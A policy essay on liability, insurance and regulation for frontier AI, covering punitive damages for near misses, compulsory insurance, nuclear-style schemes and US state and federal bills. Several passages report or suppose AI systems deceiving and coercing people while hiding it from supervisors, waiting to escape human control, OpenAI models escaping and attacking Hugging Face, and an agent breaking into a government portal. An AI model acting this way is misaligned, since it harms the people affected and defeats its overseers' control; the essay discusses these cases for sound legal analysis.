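The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a developer that takes reasonable care may owe nothing. If the developer were sure that a court would accept the advanced programme, it would choose that programme because it would pay $50 million and face no liability.

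He thinks negligence also encourages the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak. A developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million, so under any rule it would not spend $200 million to avoid liability.

### Risking more to survive

Liability can make a developer more reckless after an accident. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets faces $8 billion in claims. If it carries on carefully, it will go bankrupt when the court rules, and its shareholders will get nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 20% chance of making $10 billion, which would leave them $7 billion after it paid the claims. If the new model causes another disaster, the shareholders are no worse off.

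Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". He worries about it because developers are already racing to build AI more capable than people, and one in financial trouble might race faster. A negligence rule may reduce the temptation, since the developer still has a chance of winning the case and further recklessness would look bad to the jury. Regulators of banks and insurers deal with the same problem by taking control of a company before its money runs out, a power no AI regulator has.

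### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a harm that its developer could pay for, but failed in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for taking that risk.

In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would therefore receive an extra $20 million.

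That award is large enough only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a modest harm and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion one. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million. If the court added $100 million to the damages in the modest case, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million of it, because that case arises one time in ten. The court would have to add $1 billion to make the developer bear the whole risk.

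Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets out a formula that can make this correction:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is the punitive award to one claimant, and *N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for. *C*ₚ is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If the modest harm in the example is $5 million, *C*ₜ is 10% of that, or $500,000. *C*ₚ / *C*ₜ is then 10, and the award is $1 billion. But Weil also suggests that juries could use the harm the system has actually done for *C*ₜ, which would make the ratio 1 and reduce the award to $100 million. Courts therefore need to estimate the chance of the smaller harm as well as the larger one.

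The last term measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, compared with the average for all compensable harms. Teaching a pharmacy chatbot about drug interactions would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a patient with a bleeding ulcer would receive little or nothing extra. Stopping a system from deceiving its supervisors might reduce the risk of catastrophe a great deal.

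American law makes such an award difficult. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based an award on a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the $1 billion in this example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A statute would at least give developers notice of the penalty, though it could not override a constitutional limit. It could also send part of the money to an AI safety fund, as Weil (2024) suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, so that a few claimants would not receive fortunes for harm they never suffered.

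### Will smaller harms come first?

Punitive damages can work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can make developers account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most they can pay. If there are only ten near misses, the disaster can be only ten times larger than that. The example above assumes 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. If the chance of the modest harm were 0.1% instead of 10%, the court would have to award $100 billion.

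The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Weil describes an AI that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, he accepts that it would work poorly if developers expected few near misses, and that they might learn to prevent near misses without doing much about the larger danger.

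A near miss must also injure someone who can sue before a court can award punitive damages. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind. But Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and it might not have had a negligence claim to support such damages.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil would ask experts to test the AI system for each route to catastrophe they can think of. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is able to take it, and the chance that it would if it were able. If both are 1%, the combined chance is 0.01%, and a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected loss of $100 million, the figure used above.

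Small disagreements would greatly change the award. The $1 billion award would fall to $90 million if the developer's expert put both chances at 0.3%, and rise to $9 billion if the claimant's expert put them at 3%. Both figures would also leave out any route nobody had thought of.

Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate of the risk and have to make it earlier, while a jury has seen how the system failed. The jury's advantage is limited, because Weil also wants juries to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. Experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to investigate, but under his rule they should not consider those dangers more likely because of it.

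### When does insurance reduce risk?

A start-up could not pay a $1 billion award, so Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer would be allowed to deploy its system only if it found an insurer or showed that it had enough capital of its own, which would give insurers some of the power of a licensing agency.

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that will not pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but he reports failures as well as successes.

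American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Studies suggest that insurance has reduced the risk of catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but has sometimes made routine pollution worse. Some cyber insurers have paid for lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information, which reduces the insurers' costs without making anyone safer.

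Insurers tend to work hardest at prevention when they specialise in one industry and cover a few large clients for very large losses. Trout uses this to compare two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must insure** | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most capable models |
| **Amount of cover** | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
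| **Harms covered** | Mostly routine ones, as insurers may exclude catastrophes | Specified catastrophes, including weapons and infrastructure failure |
| **Can a developer use its own insurance subsidiary?** | Yes | No |
| **Likely result** | Little extra effort to prevent catastrophes | One specialised insurer with a strong reason to prevent them |

Trout prefers the narrow version, but the market would probably not supply it on its own. His industry contacts suggested that a few insurers might sell cover of several hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the policy limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

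Trout also wants strict liability, which Ramakrishnan argues against. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered every developer might prefer to keep safety standards low. Ramakrishnan objects partly because strict liability gives developers too little reason to prevent harm they could not pay for. Strict liability up to the insured amount would largely avoid this problem, because the insurer would pay. His separate argument that strict liability discourages useful models would still apply.

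Even the narrow policy would cover only a tiny part of the largest disasters. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. An insurer that can lose no more than $2 billion has no more financial reason than the developer to distinguish a $2 billion accident from a $1 trillion one. Trout expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of the largest too, but this is close to Weil's assumption about near misses and could fail for the same reason.

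Insurers are also better at pricing dangers they have already identified. They have handled nuclear accidents reasonably well, but the 11 September 2001 attacks and the long closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. They could start to study the chance that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, but they cannot price a kind of failure nobody has imagined.

Another proposal, "shared residual liability," would make each developer pay part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophes (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each developer would then have a reason to share safety tools with its rivals and to object to their reckless plans, though it might not learn of those plans in time.

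### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power regulation already combines insurance, shared liability and licensing. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could ruin them and insurers would cover only a fraction of the damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy $50 million to $65 million in private insurance. The federal government guaranteed a further layer of coverage, and the law capped the operators' liability.

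Today American nuclear operators carry about $500 million of insurance per site. After a larger accident, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Under the revised Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the operator provides at least €700 million, its government €500 million, and the member states together €300 million.

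The international conventions make the operator pay regardless of fault, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else. This gives them one clear defendant. Germany and Austria objected when governments drafted the Paris Convention, because a careless supplier could escape responsibility.

Choosing one defendant is harder for AI. A hospital chatbot may depend on a developer, a company that modified the model and the hospital itself. Tran points out that the companies closest to the victim are often too small to pay. Trout would make the developer solely responsible, but only for a narrow set of catastrophes.

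Weil rejects the nuclear model because a liability cap relieves developers of the risks he wants them to worry about. He adds that regulators know how to keep nuclear plants safe, but that no rules could ensure the safety of AI of unlimited capability, short of a global ban on building it.

However, a liability cap reduces what a company can lose only if the company is worth more than the cap. Japan put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 disaster, and the government took control of the company. A $16 billion cap would remove a great deal of deterrence for a developer worth $500 billion but none for one worth $5 billion. Nuclear regulators also don't rely on liability to prevent accidents. An American operator needs a licence to build and run a reactor, and government inspectors work at every plant.

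### Refusing a release in advance

A regulator that must approve releases in advance can stop a dangerous one even if the developer is bankrupt or expects never to face a lawsuit. But the regulator has to decide when the danger justifies a refusal.

Suppose a new model would bring society $2 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The regulator should refuse it if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. If the chance is really 0.5%, approving the model costs society $3 billion on average, because the expected harm is $5 billion. If it is really 0.05%, refusing the model costs society $1.5 billion on average, because society gives up $2 billion in benefits to avoid $500 million in expected harm.

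Current tests could easily fail to distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% risk. Whether a model is released then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under prior approval, the model stays off the market until the developer shows that it is safe enough. Under liability, the developer can release it without showing this, and is deterred only if it fears losing a lawsuit later. Approval is therefore more cautious when nobody can measure the risk, but more expensive if the risk turns out to be small.

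Officials may be too strict, because the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom notices a product that never appeared. If a refusal is temporary, the developer can run more tests and apply again, and society loses only the benefits the product would have provided during the delay. A wrong approval may be impossible to correct, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights.

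A refusal may also achieve less than it seems to. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within 18 months. Keeping such a model off the market would give software companies time to fix security holes, but would not keep the ability from criminals for long. The delay could leave everyone less safe if the model was the best tool for finding those holes.

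Support for regulating AI before it causes harm has grown among tort scholars. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that detailed safety regulation might be premature, but in 2026 he called ex ante regulation urgent because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging. Weil still prefers liability, but would consider an approval system like the one for new medicines if near misses proved rare.

### Models that never leave the company

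Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing at least one of the models. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own research and never apply for approval.

To cover such models, regulators would have to act earlier, as nuclear regulators do when they license a plant before it has any fuel. They could require companies to get permission before training a model with computing power above a set threshold, or before using it internally as an agent. Before training there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge the company's security, its monitoring and the behaviour of its earlier models. They would also need a way to detect unreported large training runs, such as information from data centres.

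Negligence law already covers internal use, without anyone having to define in advance which models are dangerous. Weil's compulsory insurance would also start before training, with premiums based on the capabilities the developer expected the model to have. Both negligence law and compulsory insurance still depend on someone being able to pay for the harm.

### Harm that crosses borders

A court can easily seize assets only in its own country, and an agency can inspect only the companies within its reach, but AI can cause harm across borders. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into a foreign government's system, Australia's Medicare portal. Tran describes a more ordinary case, in which a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and it gives patients wrong information. The patients can sue the local company, but it is unclear what the American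 developer owes them.

Even a patient who wins against a foreign developer may not be able to collect. If the developer has no assets in her country, she has to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and it may refuse. Weil suggests treaties in which countries enforce each other's judgments, which would also make it less attractive for developers to move to countries with weak liability laws. The treaties would do little about harm that a government caused, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in foreign courts.

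The nuclear treaties show how slowly such cooperation can develop. Western European countries signed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to countries worldwide, followed in 1963. Governments did not agree to link the two until 1988. Before then, an operator under one convention was not automatically liable to victims in a country that had joined the other. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid foreign victims nothing. Tran notes that China remains outside both.

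An international fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. During the pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme Covax compensated people for serious side effects regardless of fault, including in countries with weak courts. Tran doubts that taxpayers should finance a similar fund for AI, because private companies would keep the profits while the public paid for the losses. A levy on developers would answer that objection, but countries would have to agree on how much each developer paid and which incidents the fund covered.

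Regulators can reach some foreign developers by controlling access to the domestic market. The European Union could bar a company from selling there unless it insured its models against harm anywhere in the world, and few large developers would want to lose European customers. This would give the EU no control over a developer that sells nothing in Europe, or over a criminal who has downloaded that developer's model.

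## How can litigation and regulation be combined?

Most countries use both litigation and regulation, so they have to decide how much each should affect the other. Four kinds of legal rule do most of this work:

- **Breach as evidence:** breaking a safety rule helps an injured person prove negligence.
- **Compliance defence:** following the rules protects a company from some or all liability.
- **Private right of action:** private people can go to court to enforce a public rule.
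- **Preemption:** federal law displaces state law.

### An agent that passed every test

Suppose a law requires developers to run 200 safety tests on an AI agent before releasing it. A developer runs all 200, the agent passes, and auditors confirm the results. A hospital then uses the agent to order drugs. When a supplier runs out of a morphine solution, the agent orders one ten times stronger and leaves the dosing instructions unchanged. A patient stops breathing and suffers brain damage, harm valued at $3 million.

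None of the 200 tests covered substitutions. A month before the release, one of the developer's engineers had reported that the agent sometimes swapped products without warning, but nobody followed up.

### If the developer breaks a rule

In most American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if legislators passed the law to protect people like the victim from the kind of accident that happened. In other states, it is evidence for the jury to weigh. Using safety laws this way helps with the courts' lack of expertise, because specialists have already decided part of what a careful developer should do. European judges will soon presume that a product was defective if it did not comply with a relevant safety rule.

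The patient gains nothing from this, because the developer broke no rule. Even if it had skipped ten tests, she would have to show that one of them would have revealed the problem. Breaches of reporting duties help injured people even less. If the developer had published its safety plan a month late, it would have broken the law, but the delay would not have caused the overdose.

### If the developer follows every rule

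American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care and let the jury decide whether the company should have done more. The patient's lawyer could find the engineer's warning through discovery and argue that a careful company would have acted on it. This lets a court make up for a gap in the rules, but the developer can't be sure when it has done enough.

A full compliance defence gives the developer that certainty. It would also leave the patient with no claim against the developer, though she could still sue the hospital. Suppose a test for substitutions would cost $100,000 and reduce the chance of her injury from 10% to 2%. The test would prevent $240,000 of harm on average, so a developer that expected to pay for the injury would run it. With a full defence, the developer would save nothing by running the test.

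The defence also gives companies more reason to lobby for weak rules, since a weak rule would be cheap to follow and still protect them from lawsuits. Michigan gave manufacturers of federally approved drugs almost complete immunity in the 1990s and repealed it in 2023.

Some proposals would protect developers from liability in return for disclosure. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which paired a conditional liability shield with a duty to publish information about a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). This could encourage developers to be more open, but a developer that disclosed a danger might have less reason to fix it.

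A partial defence keeps more of the incentive. For example, the law could bar punitive damages against a company that followed the rules but still make it compensate the patient. The developer in the example would then have run the $100,000 test. Alternatively, courts could presume that a compliant company was not at fault. Texas does this for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards, but claimants can rebut the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator. The second exception would discourage developers from hiding an engineer's warning, and Ramakrishnan's proposal of extra damages for failing to investigate would discourage them from ignoring it.

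The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), written for state legislatures, would make testing and safety protocols factors in deciding whether a model was defective. Passing all 200 tests would help the developer's defense, but a court could still find the model defective. The institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would make compliance irrelevant to liability, because victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. But it covers only catastrophic harm, so a single hospital patient could not sue under it.

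The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection for compliant companies, would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. The substitution test example supports this. Regulators will always leave some dangers off their lists, and a company that knows about an unlisted danger should have a reason to deal with it.

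### Letting private people enforce public rules

A private right of action helps when regulators lack the staff or the will to enforce a rule. American environmental laws have allowed "citizen suits" since 1970. Someone who fishes in a polluted river can sue the factory responsible after giving the government 60 days' notice, unless officials are already pursuing the case in court. Fines go to the Treasury, but the factory may have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

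Letting people sue over violations can make companies take a rule seriously, but it can also produce penalties far larger than the harm. A 2008 Illinois law lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 if a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. In 2023, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its workers' fingerprints, because each scan counted as a separate violation. In 2024, legislators limited each person to a single award.

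A private right of action would not help the hospital patient, because there was no breach to sue over. It would also be hard to use against a developer that failed to publish a safety plan. Federal courts hear only claimants with a concrete injury, and hardly anyone could show that a missing document had injured them. State courts can be more flexible about this, but officials are better placed to enforce this kind of duty.

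### When federal law replaces state law

Congress can override state law expressly, and federal law also prevails when a company cannot obey both. Two Supreme Court cases show how much the outcome depends on what Congress has written. Charles Riegel sued after a balloon catheter burst during a procedure on his heart. The court rejected his claims in 2008 because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter through its strictest process, and Congress had barred states from adding different requirements for medical devices. A year later, the court let Diana Levine, who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, keep her award against the manufacturer. The agency had also approved the drug's label, but Congress had not written a similar bar for prescription drugs.

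If Congress limited state-law claims over AI agents as it has for catheters, the hospital patient would probably lose her case, despite the engineer's warning. If it overrode only state testing and reporting rules, she could still sue for negligence. People who discuss "preempting state AI law" often don't say which they mean.

Either version gives developers more consistent rules, which Frazier wants. But it also removes state rules as a backup if a future president neglects to enforce the federal rules, or if a court strikes them down while leaving the ban on state rules in place.

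### The American mixture in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. These laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). After the fight over California's vetoed 2024 bill, state legislators began to focus more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed.

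Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* defines these as outcomes that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. Developers must review it every year and publish a report before releasing a new model.

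Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The state can penalise a large developer that breaks the framework it wrote for itself, which gives developers a reason to promise little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and is enforced by the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets injured people sue over a breach of its safety duties.

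These laws therefore leave most injury claims to ordinary tort law. The hospital patient could still sue, even though her case falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, victims could use the published framework to show what the developer had promised to do.

The federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to stop states from regulating AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this to concern that too much regulation would hold back AI development. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override those laws by itself, so the main effort to block them has been in Congress.

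Before the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach it to federal spending. His opponent Maria Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) that states would have to choose between protecting people from AI and taking a share of $42 billion for broadband.

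In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different bargain in their draft Great American AI Act. It would have created federal rules for developers and overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would have left laws on companion chatbots in place but might have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

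In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. The draft was stronger than the state laws on one point. Its definition of a reportable incident did not require anyone to have suffered harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

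Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. This version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. It would have preserved laws that protect children and general laws, including tort law. By December, Trahan had revised the bill so it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

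### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe a new liability rule for only one, the SAFE AI Act.

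| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy |
| **Who evaluates models** | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| **Regulator's main power** | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approving each advanced model before release | Setting binding standards, blocking releases and limiting how fast capabilities grow |
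| **Liability** | Ordinary tort law, under the July text | No new rule reported | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| **State law** | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| **The hospital patient** | Has to prove negligence or a defect | Probably the same, and the developer could cite its federal approval | Might win without proving carelessness |

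The FRONTIER bill would do the most to improve the information available to officials and courts. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version lists loss of control as a reportable incident, apparently even if nobody is hurt. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A jury answers much the same question in a negligence case, but the verifier would answer it before an accident. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and could renew the final order after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the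 Secretary would have to justify the order.

State attorneys general could also enforce the reporting and verification duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. State enforcement partly addresses Congress's old fear that a president will abandon a programme. But according to *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case. A president who wanted to protect a developer could have the Justice Department sue and then settle for a small penalty.

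The bill would also make licensed verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Someone seriously injured could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that backs private oversight, praised the bill and called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. The immunity would make that accountability much harder to achieve. It might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence and clients.

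Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say its licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would be better than informal approval because developers could see what the law required and courts could check whether officials had followed it.

Licensing can stop a release so dangerous that liability would not deter it, but it does not by itself cover a model that a company uses only internally. The government's approval might also sway a jury, even if the law gave it no formal weight. If an approved model hurt the hospital patient, she would have to explain why the developer should have done more than federal officials asked.

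The **SAFE AI** draft goes furthest in using both litigation and regulation. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which covers the gap that licensing alone would leave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

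The draft's liability rule is most useful for accidents involving agents. Hugging Face might be able to recover its losses from OpenAI without establishing a duty of care under ordinary negligence law. The hospital patient could argue that ordering the stronger morphine was an unintended action against her, but the developer might reply that it was only a mistake in an order the hospital had asked for. The rule might not help someone like Heyneman, whose own agent committed him to a sponsorship he couldn't afford, because he was the user rather than a third party.

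In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. States would remain free to experiment, but developers could still face many different rules.

The draft has two practical problems. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. It also depends on the government hiring enough people who can test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. That is plausible, but the AI Office's small staff shows how hard it can be to build such a team.

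Some legislators would rather make it easier to sue. One House Democrat has circulated a draft to help people harmed by AI win damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours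 of finishing an assessment. The draft would override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

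Some of the features that drew attention in Anthropic's draft bill had close counterparts in the July version of FRONTIER. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* emphasised the high threshold and the Commerce Department's exclusive power to stop a model. FRONTIER used almost the same threshold and also made Commerce the only federal body that could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and FRONTIER had a similar rule for auditors.

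The two bills differ on who may evaluate a model. Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, whereas FRONTIER would require the largest developers' verifiers to hold a licence. Licensing would give officials a better chance to reject a firm that lacked the skill or was too close to the developers.

### Private certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose whether to accept extra oversight. The government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, and a developer that joined one would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, people could not sue the developer under tort law when a customer misused its models. Laws on civil rights and consumer protection would still apply.

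The hospital patient could still sue the certified developer under this arrangement, because nobody misused the agent. But suppose a thief tricked the agent into ordering morphine for him to sell, and one of his buyers died. The buyer's family could not sue the developer. They could sue the thief, but he might have no money.

Ball's plan would help with several weaknesses of regulation. Private bodies can pay for scarce experts and change their standards without waiting for legislators. They would oversee the company as a whole, which suits AI because, according to Ball, models change almost weekly. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

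The plan works only if developers fear misuse lawsuits. A developer that expected such claims to cost $5 million a year would join a scheme that cost $2 million, but one that expected to pay $500,000 would not. Strong tort law therefore makes the offer attractive, even though the offer takes part of that law away.

Competition between private overseers could also lead to weak standards, because developers might choose the most lenient overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies were paid by the banks selling mortgage investments, and they gave their highest grades to investments that later collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on officials noticing that an overseer has become too lenient, which requires some of the expertise the government hoped to get from the private overseers.

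The definition of misuse would also be important. OpenAI's main defence in *Raine* is that a suicidal teenager misused ChatGPT. If certification covered cases like his, it would protect developers from some of the strongest claims against them. A rule limited to customers who deliberately use a model to harm someone else would fit Ball's purpose better.

### Registering frontier models

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments should begin by finding out which models exist. Under her plan, developers would have to register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. They would tell the government each model's size and training data, how they had tested it, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential.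 Developers would not have to run any particular test or meet a safety standard, but they would face penalties for giving incomplete or fraudulent information.

Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check its registration, much as employers have to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. This would give foreign developers a reason to register, because they would otherwise lose customers. If officials suspended a model's registration, businesses would have to stop using it, and software could check the registration each time a business used the model.

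Registration could help courts as well as regulators. In the morphine case, the developer's filing should have mentioned the engineer's warning. If it did, the patient could use the filing to prove that the developer knew about the danger, provided the confidentiality rules let a judge order its release. If the filing left out the warning, regulators could penalise the developer. Either way, the developer would have made a record before the accident, so it could not have tailored that account to a lawsuit over it.

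The proposal is a modest first step and, like other reporting duties, could discourage developers from testing. Officials would therefore need the power to require missing tests, a power Hadfield leaves to later regulation. The off-switch could cause harm if a hospital suddenly lost a system it relied on, so officials would need a way to phase out some uses. A criminal running a downloaded model on his own computer also would not check whether it was registered.

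The July version of FRONTIER contained a much more limited form of registration than Hadfield's. A large developer would have to file its owners, addresses and contact details every year, or pay $10,000 for each day it was late. Officials would then know whom to call after an accident, but under Hadfield's version they would also learn what the company knew before it happened.
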